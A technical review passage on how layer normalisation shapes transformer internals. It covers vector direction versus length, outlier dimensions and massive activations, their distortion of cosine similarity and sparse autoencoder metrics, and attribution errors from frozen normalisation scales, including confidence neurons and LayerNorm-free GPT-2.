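That doesn't count against normalisation as the cause, because Dynamic Tanh also fixes the angles. The only linear changes of basis it allows are reordering coordinates, flipping their signs and scaling them all by the same factor. The control therefore can't separate the effect of normalisation from that of other mechanisms that favour a rotation, as Murphy and Brostow acknowledge.

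Murphy and Brostow ran a more informative test on a convolutional video classifier with batch normalisation, which leaves the scale of each channel free. Its directions still agreed with those of five families of video transformers at least as well as the transformers' directions agreed with each other. When rotated into the transformers' spaces, its directions produced the intended label in 57% to 98% of clips for four of the five families. Models can evidently agree up to a rotation even when one model's architecture doesn't fix its angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the agreement comes from the data, because models trained on the same world learn the same relations between concepts, but they didn't test this.

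### Whether length carries meaning

In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) argues that a vector's length matters as well as its direction, and that layer normalisation obscures the true shape of a model's computation by rescaling and centring the residual stream at each step. Manson therefore follows the unnormalised stream from sublayer to sublayer, adds up the length of each step and a measure of how sharply the path bends, and calls the total "semantic surface area". In two small models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b, this total differed between responses that three other language models had classified as more or less transparent or manipulative.

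The results don't test the claim about normalisation, because testing it would require repeating the analysis on normalised vectors. The description is also inaccurate for the two models in the study, which both use RMSNorm. RMSNorm doesn't centre vectors, and it rescales the copy passed to each sublayer rather than the stream itself. Manson defines step length through the model's output weights so that distances reflect changes in the output scores, but a model normalises the stream before applying those weights. Doubling a vector therefore counts as a large step, even though it would leave the output scores unchanged.

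*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares the damage from changing the direction of activation vectors with the damage from changing their length. It tests Pythia-410M, a language model with layer normalisation, by moving the vectors the same distance either sideways or along their own direction. The vectors were typically 15 to 25 long. A sideways move of length 1 increased the model's loss by 0.368, which was 42.9 times the increase from a move along the vector. The ratio averaged 6.8 for moves of length 5 or less. It averaged only 1.7 for moves of length 10 or more, probably because both kinds of damage were approaching a maximum.

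By contrast, on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, changes in length reduced accuracy much more than changes in direction did. Length therefore affects the model's output, even though every sublayer reads a rescaled copy of the stream. This may be due to the turning effect described above, since lengthening the stream at one layer makes every later update smaller relative to it.

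Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, ran a related test on ten larger models. Guda set aside the direction of the token the model was about to predict and a few directions along which prompts differed most, leaving a remainder of thousands of dimensions. One intervention, early in the network, shuffled the coordinates of this remainder and flipped their signs at random, which preserves its length but destroys its direction. The other intervention halved the remainder's length.

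| Change to the remainder | Shift in next-token probabilities (KL divergence) | Outputs unchanged | Outputs different from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction scrambled | 2.846 nats | 6.1% | 64.8% |
| Length halved | 0.047 nats | 38.8% | 12.4% |

The sixtyfold difference in the first column overstates the contrast between scrambling and halving the remainder, because scrambling moves it by about 1.4 times its own length and halving by only 0.5 times. Some of the difference also comes directly from normalisation. If the remainder makes up most of the vector, halving it almost halves the whole vector, and the next normalisation restores the length. Halving still makes the unaltered parts twice as strong relative to the remainder, and later updates change the stream's direction more.

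Halving the length still changed 61% of the outputs, though most of them changed only slightly. The tests therefore suggest that direction matters far more than length for predicting the next token, but not that length is irrelevant.

Guda also reports that, across eighteen models, the lengths of stream vectors fall within a narrow range. If so, dividing by length scales most vectors by nearly the same amount, and feature strengths stay roughly comparable between them after normalisation. A narrow range also means that length can carry little information.

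### Sublayers without access to length

A sublayer that receives no information about the stream's length cannot adjust its output to be large enough to make a difference. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, considered this as an explanation for a pattern they found in five of seven families of language models. In those models, each layer's contribution to the stream tends to partly cancel that of the layer just before it. The average cosine between the two was about −0.2, and in some cases as low as −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

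They reasoned that when the residual stream vector is long, a sublayer that doesn't adjust for this will add too little to have much effect. Training might therefore favour contributions that are too large and are then corrected. They call this lack of information about length "layernorm blindness".

The evidence mostly counts against this explanation. Gemma 2 also normalises each sublayer's output, which should make the length of the stream easier to predict, but the cancellation is more pronounced there than in the original Gemma. OLMo 2 no longer normalises the input to its sublayers, only their output, and still shows strong cancellation. GPT-2 does normalise the input, which removes the stream's length from it, but shows no such pattern. Removing length from the sublayers' input is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the cancellation.

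The cancellation is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer by a linear map and examined its effect on the main directions in the previous layer's contribution. The map cancelled many of these directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. A layer that was only compensating for an oversized contribution would shrink all of it by the same proportion. They suggest instead that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this.

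Another of their experiments bears on whether strength survives normalisation. They scaled one layer's contribution to the stream to between zero and twice its usual size before it reached the next layer. The next layer's output opposed the contribution more strongly as it grew, and the relationship was almost linear. In the models that normalise their sublayers' inputs, including Llama 3.1 8B, on which they mainly report, the next layer could respond this way only because the rest of the stream stayed the same, as $b$ does in $f+b$ and $2f+b$.

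## Learned gains, outlier dimensions and the measures they distort

Standardisation puts every activation vector on the same sphere, but layer normalisation's learned gains and biases can leave the outputs very unevenly spread. For example, the standardised vectors P = (1, 1, −1, −1), Q = (1, −1, 1, −1) and R = (−1, 1, 1, −1) are at right angles to each other. The table shows the cosines between them if training raises either the first gain from 1 to 5 or the first bias from 0 to 4.

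| Pair | Standardised | First gain of 5 | First bias of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| P and R | 0 | −0.86 | 0.87 |

A large gain increases the variance of its coordinate, so the cosine between two inputs depends mostly on whether they have the same sign in that coordinate. A large bias increases the coordinate's mean, which makes all inputs look similar by cosine.

Gains also make the vectors unequal in length. RMSNorm turns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) into two vectors of length 2, but a gain of 5 on the first dimension, with the other gains at 1, makes the first vector five times as long as the second.

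Some of the unevenness can arise before the gains are applied, because layer normalisation standardises each input separately. A coordinate that is much larger than the others in every input is still much larger after standardisation. Batch normalisation would remove that difference, because it standardises each coordinate across inputs.

### How one coordinate can decide a cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine between two vectors $u$ and $v$. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

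$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_iv_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

For P and Q with the large gain, the first coordinate contributes 0.89 and the other three together contribute −0.04.

They averaged these terms over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four transformers whose vectors have 768 coordinates. If the vectors pointed equally in all directions, the average cosine would be close to zero.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
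|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate has an average value of 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Researchers call such coordinates outlier dimensions. Earlier work had interpreted high cosine similarity between a model's vectors as a sign that they all crowd into a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel show that the crowding is mostly along one to three axes. Outlier dimensions may also explain why Wu and colleagues found that cosine similarity rises with depth in trained BERT and GPT-2.

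Outlier dimensions also affect which tokens appear similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosine similarities between tokens explained only 5% of the variance in the original ones. Cosine similarity at that layer therefore mostly compares tokens on a single coordinate. In all four models, the outlier dimensions responded especially to full stops and to the first token of a text.

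The remedy is to subtract each coordinate's mean over a corpus and divide by its standard deviation. Batch normalisation does the same calculation, which leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. Afterwards, cosine similarities agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. The late layers, which had seemed to lose word meanings, now did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions have a high variance as well as a large mean.

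### The search for a cause in BERT

BERT is a post-norm model, so each layer ends with a layer normalisation whose gains and biases directly scale and shift the vectors that researchers study. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates, and their gains and biases make up 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

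Setting those 48 numbers to zero raised the model's loss at predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to randomly chosen coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. BERT's score on a sentence-similarity test fell by 44 points. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the two coordinates before fine-tuning, the model lost at most 2.9 points on any task, so fine-tuning can compensate for their removal.

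The size of the parameters doesn't fully explain the damage. Zeroing the 24 largest gains anywhere in the model, along with their biases, raised the loss to 2.74, and zeroing the 24 largest biases, along with their gains, raised it to 3.42. The damage was greatest when the zeroed parameters belonged to the same coordinate across layers.

The damage in this experiment shows that BERT relies on the coordinate, but not that the gains and biases cause outlier dimensions. Zeroing a coordinate's gain and bias sets it to zero in the layer's output, whatever made it large. GPT-2 also has coordinates of this kind, although it is a pre-norm model whose layers don't end with a normalisation. For GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed weights in the last linear map of each layer. Removing one coordinate raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, and removing six made perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more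 than 300 times higher.

Timkey and van Schijndel's results seem to contradict this. They found that removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. However, they removed a coordinate from one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues removed outlier dimensions from every layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed BERT's outlier dimensions in the last layer alone, they also found little harm.

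Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced the outliers to the position embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's position in the text. In BERT, one coordinate stands out in the embedding of the first position, and after the first layer normalisation it stands out in every token. They argue that standardisation shrinks the outlier, the gain and bias restore it, and the residual connections carry it to higher layers. Since all positions share the same gain and bias, all tokens end up with the outlier. For tokens after the first, layer normalisation seems to have produced the outlier rather than preserved it.

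To test the role of position, they trained RoBERTa with and without position embeddings. The outliers appeared only in the model with position embeddings. Both models used layer normalisation, so layer normalisation alone is apparently not enough to cause outliers. But the model without position embeddings barely learned to predict words, with a perplexity of 354 against 4.3 for the other, and it may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little.

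Luo and colleagues also deleted the outlier coordinates from the vectors of BERT and RoBERTa. This improved the match between cosines and human ratings of sentence similarity on all seven datasets, from 0.59 to 0.63 for BERT on one. Linear classifiers trained on the vectors did equally well with and without these coordinates, because a classifier, unlike a cosine, can learn to give an unhelpful coordinate little weight.

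A third explanation is word frequency. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that the values of BERT's two outlier dimensions correlate with how often a token occurs in the training data. Without these dimensions, BERT also loses an attention pattern in which most tokens attend to the same few, usually punctuation or the special tokens that separate sentences.

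They then trained a smaller BERT three times from the same starting weights, with different versions of the data. They scored each model on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, before and after removing its most damaging outlier dimension.

| Training data | Accuracy | Without the worst outlier | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 points |
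| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 points |
| Separators after every sentence, many frequent tokens replaced with rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 points |

The last row supports the frequency explanation, because evening out the frequencies almost removed the effect. The middle row fits it less well, because making the most common special token rarer increased the damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one instead of two. They also caution that replacing tokens made the third model worse overall, which could partly explain its smaller drop.

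Puccetti and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions come from skewed word frequencies rather than from the transformer architecture. They found none in a protein model and an audio model, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But an image transformer, which has no words, had two, and removing them lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 92.5% to 84.9%. All three models had the same normalisation layers, so something else must explain why only the image transformer had outliers.

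These experiments show that a model's gains and biases can keep an outlier large, and that the data affect whether one forms. They don't show whether outliers would form without layer normalisation, because none of them removed it or changed its form. Experiments by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suggest that the Adam optimiser, rather than normalisation, causes the outliers in the residual stream.

### Massive activations and the placement of normalisation

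In larger pre-norm models, the most extreme values occur at only a few tokens. Massive activations, commonly defined as values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, usually appear at the first token or at punctuation. These tokens are often also attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention whatever the text is about.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers write huge values into a few coordinates of the residual stream. Later layers add comparatively little, so the values stay there until a layer near the end cancels them by writing the opposite values. In all seven models they examined, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the sequence.

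Normalisation then makes the vectors at these tokens nearly identical. Suppose the stream contains (1000, 500, 1, −2) at one token and (1000, 500, −3, 1) at another. RMSNorm gives about (1.79, 0.89, 0.00, 0.00) for both, and the last two coordinates differ by less than 0.01. Attention heads therefore receive almost the same vector from every such token, which makes it easy for them to use these tokens as a default target.

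The learned gains help create massive activations at punctuation. The embeddings of full stops and newlines point in nearly the same direction as the vector of RMSNorm gains, so they are unusually long after normalisation. In early attention heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, as the first token always does, and later layers treat them similarly.

Sun and colleagues tested whether normalisation is necessary by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the normalisation. One alternative, sandwich normalisation, adds an RMSNorm to the output of each sublayer. A variant of it normalises the queries and keys instead of the whole input to attention. The last, Dynamic Tanh, squashes each coordinate separately.

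| Normalisation | Largest activation | Attention-sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, with queries and keys normalised | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The largest activation was 7 to 41 times smaller in the alternatives, and those models predicted text equally well or slightly better. Extreme values of this size are therefore a side effect of plain pre-norm training and aren't necessary for predicting text well. Attention sinks can also form without them, since the model with Dynamic Tanh had the most sinks.

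Sun and colleagues write that Dynamic Tanh prevents massive activations entirely. The largest activation with it was 153, which is still above the usual threshold of 100, though it may not be 1,000 times the median. The largest activation also varied with other choices. With pre-norm throughout, it ranged from 291 with very small attention heads to 12,275 without weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. Doubling the training data halved the largest activation to 1,848.

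*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) explains why pre-norm models tolerate such large values. Each sublayer receives a rescaled copy of the stream, so a vector's length hardly affects the next sublayer's output. Length does affect training, because a change of a given size to a vector ten times as long changes the rescaled copy only a tenth as much, which makes the gradient a tenth as large. The first token collects gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it, and the paper builds on a proposal that a long vector at the first token is useful because it damps those gradients.

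They checked the relation by deleting large coordinates one at a time and measuring the gradient. The gradient's length multiplied by the vector's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as predicted. But deleting even the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the product would have varied little even if the gradient hadn't changed.

Their experiments on weight decay are more informative. When they continued training without weight decay from a point near the peak, the typical size of activations kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% even at a constant learning rate. The peak of the massive activation scaled roughly with one over the square root of the weight-decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak. This agrees with Sun and colleagues, who saw very large activations without weight decay.

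Chance seems to determine which coordinates become massive. Three training runs of Pythia-410M, identical except for the random seed, had no overlap in their three largest coordinates. Standardisation treats all coordinates alike, so it could not have caused this difference. Pre-norm makes it easy for large values to develop, but the random seed, the optimiser and the training data also affect where they develop and how large they become.

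### One dominant axis and sparse autoencoders

Massive activations can distort the evaluation of sparse autoencoders. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single axis, the first principal component. This is mainly because a few tokens have massive activations. A token 50 times as far from the average as the others contributes 2,500 times as much variance.

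Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by the share of variance it explains. If $w$ is the dominant axis's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction is

$$U_{\text{total}}=w\,U_{\text{axis}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Autoencoders rebuild the dominant axis almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and $U_{\text{rest}}\approx U_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. If the axis has 99% of the variance, an autoencoder that misses a third of the rest still explains 99.67% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant axis, a fraction about 890 times the reported error. Most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another is outside that axis.

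The second problem concerns which features seem important. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the autoencoder's output and recording how much worse the model predicts text. In GPT-2, the most important features by this measure were less likely than random ones to reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start, although one would expect them to reappear. Delisle and Tan counted two features from different runs as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. An average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

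This is because an autoencoder can rebuild a single axis in many ways. Most of their autoencoders were of the TopK type, which limits how many features can be active at once (here 64 per token) but not how strongly they activate. Suppose the dominant component is (1, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 1 rebuilds it. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of about 0.83, because their second coordinates cancel. The pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) also works, with strengths of about 0.63. Different random starts lead to different combinations, and the TopK objective doesn't favour any of them.

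These features look important because removing one destroys the cancellation. Without (0.6, 0.8), the reconstruction becomes (0.5, −0.67), which has a large second coordinate that was not in the original. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant axis did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 such features, about 1% of the total, and their share of the measured importance was 2 to 66 times their share of the dictionary.

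A penalty on the features' total strength should favour the single aligned feature, which needs a strength of 1 where the first pair above needs 1.67. The results fit this. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty to TopK raised the proportion of the top 50 features shared between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in the reconstruction error. ReLU autoencoders normally have this penalty, and their top features recurred in every model:

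| Model | Variance on the dominant axis | Top-50 features shared, TopK | Top-50 features shared, ReLU with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

The two Gemma 2 models, whose axes are the least dominant, also normalise the output of each sublayer. This is consistent with the smaller activations that Sun and colleagues found with sandwich normalisation, although the models differ in many other ways.

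As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract each vector's component along the dominant axis, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add the component back to the output. In the affected models, the proportion of top-50 features shared between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the axis fell by between 0.8% and 33.9%, partly because a standard autoencoder can use about 63 of its 64 active features for the dominant axis at a token with massive activations.

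With an existing autoencoder, a researcher can exclude from the ranking all features whose squared cosine with the dominant axis is 0.01 or more. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 features then recurred. These features were also somewhat more useful for changing a model's choice between "is" and "are" without side effects. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% to 32%.

Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features recurred, with or without the bypass. When the features were used to classify texts, the bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

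### Normalising or whitening before training

Normalising the vectors first can make the reported error less misleading. Delisle and Tan found this in OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2, which first standardise each vector as layer normalisation does. The error outside the dominant axis was 10.9 times the total error when measured on the original vectors, but only 1.03 times the total when measured on the normalised vectors, because rescaling removes the extra weight of the few very long vectors. For the same reason, the dominant axis in Pythia-160M has 64% of the variance just before the final layer normalisation and 6% just after it.

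Discarding the long vectors has a similar effect on the measurement. For the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the released Qwen Scope autoencoders' errors outside the axis were 92 to 220 times the total. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

An honest error measure is not the same as a better autoencoder. Delisle and Tan also trained new autoencoders on vectors prepared in different ways, and undid the preparation before measuring the error. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B were:

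| Preparation | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside the dominant axis | Model's loss with the autoencoder inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average vector subtracted | 0.040% | 32.3% | 2.50 |
| Each vector's mean and length also normalised | 0.059% | 47.4% | 2.66 |
| Dominant axis bypassed | 0.025% | 20.2% | 2.47 |
| Whitened | 0.096% | 19.6% | 2.46 |

Normalising each vector made the autoencoder worse by every measure. Whitening gave the smallest error outside the axis but the largest total error, so a researcher who looked only at explained variance would have rejected whitening. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, the error outside the axis differed by no more than about 3% across the four methods.

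The whitening in this comparison was only partial. To avoid amplifying noise, Delisle and Tan added a ten-thousandth of the largest variance to every variance before dividing. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the 3,583 axes other than the dominant one together hold about 0.1% of the variance, so most of them have variances far below the added constant and kept their relative sizes. The method mainly shrank the dominant axis, which may be why it performed so much like the bypass.

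Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with ReLU and TopK autoencoders of several sizes. Unlike a whitening layer inside a network, their whitening map stayed fixed after they computed it from a sample of activations.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
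| Accuracy of a probe on one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Effect of features limited to their own class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Whitening improved probing accuracy by about 7% for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders and lowered explained variance by about 5%. It also made the language model's text predictions slightly worse when the autoencoder was inserted. The two measures of how well features separate different properties improved only for ReLU. The largest reported gain, 372%, was from 0.021 to 0.098, which is still below TopK's score without whitening.

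Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening makes the autoencoder use some of its capacity on noise, because whitening gives every direction equal importance. Delisle and Tan's results suggest another reason for the lower explained variance. When they whitened Gemma-2-2B's activations, the total error rose by 12%, but the error outside the dominant axis rose by only 1%. Roughly nine-tenths of the additional error was therefore along the dominant axis, which carries the least information about ordinary tokens.

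## Attribution through layer normalisation, and models with the layer removed

Researchers often want to know how much each part of a transformer contributed to its output, but the final layer normalisation complicates this. The residual stream is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and feed-forward layers. If the step from the stream to the output scores were linear, each part would contribute a definite amount to a score, and the amounts would add up to that score. The step isn't linear, because layer normalisation divides the stream by a number that depends on all the parts at once.

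### The Jacobian of standardisation

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that shows how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. Write $\mathbf 1$ for the vector (1, ..., 1) and $y=(x-\mu\mathbf 1)/\sigma$ for the standardised vector, leaving out $\epsilon$ and the learned gain and bias. Raising $x_k$ slightly raises the mean by a $d$-th of that amount. It also changes the standard deviation, at the rate

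$$\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial x_k}=\frac{x_k-\mu}{d\,\sigma}=\frac{y_k}{d}$$

The quotient rule combines the two effects, with $\delta_{jk}$ equal to 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_k}=\frac1\sigma\left(\delta_{jk}-\frac1d\right)-\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{y_k}{d}=\frac1\sigma\left(\delta_{jk}-\frac1d-\frac{y_jy_k}{d}\right)$$

In matrix form, this is

$$J=\frac1\sigma\left(I-\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{d}-\frac{yy^\top}{d}\right)$$

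The second term in the brackets removes the component of a change along the uniform direction, and the third removes the component along $y$, which has length $\sqrt d$. Small changes in these two directions have no effect on the output, while changes in the other $d-2$ directions are divided by $\sigma$. Of the two removed directions, only $y$ depends on the input. RMSNorm has no mean subtraction, so it removes only changes along the input vector. The Jacobian of batch normalisation at inference is a fixed diagonal matrix, which removes no direction unless a gain is zero.

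Gradient × Input is an attribution method that multiplies each input coordinate by its derivative. For a linear function with no constant term, these products add up to the output. For layer normalisation they add up to almost nothing, because the input vector lies in the plane of the two blocked directions. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that the share of the total attribution left after the layer is $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$, and calls the loss "relevance collapse". With a variance of 2.5 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, that share is about four millionths.

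### Folding the gains and freezing the scale

Researchers usually deal with layer normalisation in two steps, folding and freezing. Folding is exact. If the next linear layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, then

$$W(\gamma\odot y+\beta)+b=\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,y+(W\beta+b)$$

so an engineer can move the gains and biases into the next layer without changing any output. Mean subtraction can move into an earlier layer, as Brody and colleagues pointed out, so only the division by $\sigma$ remains.

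Freezing is an approximation in which the researcher runs the model on an input, records $\sigma$ and then treats it as a constant, which makes the layer linear. Batch normalisation doesn't need this step at inference. In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) split the output of a self-driving car's perception network into contributions from its camera, radar and lidar. For batch normalisation they only have to set aside the constant term, but for layer normalisation they freeze the variance. They justify freezing it by stating that the entries of the rescaling step's Jacobian are near zero. In fact, the product of the Jacobian with the input vector is near zero, but the entries are not, since by the formula above the layer multiplies changes by $1/\sigma$ in all but two directions.

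Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component contributed to a token's logit, which is the token's output score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It keeps the final normalisation's scale $\sigma$ frozen. Let $c$ be the vector the component wrote to the stream, with its mean subtracted, and let $w$ contain the readout weights for the token. The estimated contribution is then $w\cdot c/\sigma$.

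This estimate can miss a large effect. Suppose the stream is (2, −2, 1, −1), one component added (2, −2, 0, 0) to it, and the readout weights are (0, 0, 1, −1). The standard deviation is 1.58, so the logit is 2/1.58, or 1.265. The component is at right angles to the readout weights, so its estimated contribution is 0. But without the component, the stream would be (0, 0, 1, −1), the standard deviation would be 0.71 and the logit would be 2.828. The component therefore more than halves the logit, a true direct effect of about −1.56, entirely by increasing the standard deviation.

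The table compares three ways of dividing the credit between this component and the rest of the stream. The gradient estimate uses the full Jacobian instead of a frozen scale.

| Part of the stream | Frozen scale | Gradient | True effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 0, 0) | 0 | −1.01 | −1.56 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1.26 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| Sum | 1.26 | 0 | −0.30 |

Only the frozen estimates add up to the logit, which makes them convenient. The gradient estimates add up to zero, which is another case of relevance collapse. The gradient gets the sign of the first component right but underestimates the effect of removing it, because derivatives describe small changes and this removal is a large one.

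A frozen scale is closer to the recomputed one when the removed component is a small part of the stream. Removing a component that is a tenth as long as the stream, and at right angles to the rest of it, changes the divisor by only 0.5%. But that change applies to the entire logit. If the logit is 20, the error is about 0.1, which is large if the component itself contributes only 0.2.

### Neurons that act through the scale

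Language models contain neurons that work like the component in this example. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons in the last feed-forward layer that have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. Training with weight decay shrinks weights that serve no purpose, so these neurons presumably do something useful. The paper calls them entropy neurons, and others call them confidence neurons.

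In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final 768-coordinate vector into logits, passes on about a dozen directions at almost zero strength. The confidence neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. Their output lengthens the stream vector, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else, and the logits move closer together. The ranking of the tokens stays nearly the same, but the model becomes less confident. In the example above, if there is a second token with the opposite readout weights, (0, 0, −1, 1), the first token has a probability of 99.7% without the component and 92.6% with it.

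Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average value and recording how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text, first with the final normalisation working as usual and then with its scale frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the effect with a frozen scale was only a small fraction of the total effect. Direct logit attribution could therefore easily overlook these neurons.

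Researchers have found confidence neurons in several model families, including LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. That model uses RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so the mechanism doesn't depend on mean subtraction. When a text repeats itself, models tend to assign a very high probability to one next token. The neurons reduce this confidence, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

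### Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2

Researchers can avoid the frozen-scale approximation by changing the model so that its scales really are constant. Heimersheim (2024) did this with GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. A constant seemed a plausible replacement because the standard deviation of the model's stream vectors doesn't vary much between tokens, apart from the first token of a text and the end-of-text token. But replacing all the scales at once damaged the model irreparably. Its loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined, compared with about 3 for the original.

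Heimersheim succeeded by replacing the scales a few at a time and fine-tuning the model in between, at first with separate constants for the two exceptional kinds of token. After about 590 million tokens of fine-tuning, the best version had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A control model with the same fine-tuning and its layer normalisation intact had a loss of 2.966. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 without layer normalisation and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, was 29.5% without layer normalisation and 30.0% with it. Guessing would give 25%, so this test isn't very informative for a model this small.

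Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replace each layer normalisation with

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is an average standard deviation, which stays constant from the moment of replacement. The result is an affine map, so it can fold completely into the next layer. They start with the normalisations in front of the feed-forward layers, go on to those that feed the queries and keys of attention and then those that feed the values, and finish with the one before the output. Between replacements, the model has two to six steps of fine-tuning to recover.

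Larger models also needed an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation of the stream vector at position $s$ of text $b$, just before the final normalisation. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_{b,s}$ over the batch, excluding first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The penalty still applies to these excluded tokens, so it pulls their scale towards that of the other tokens.

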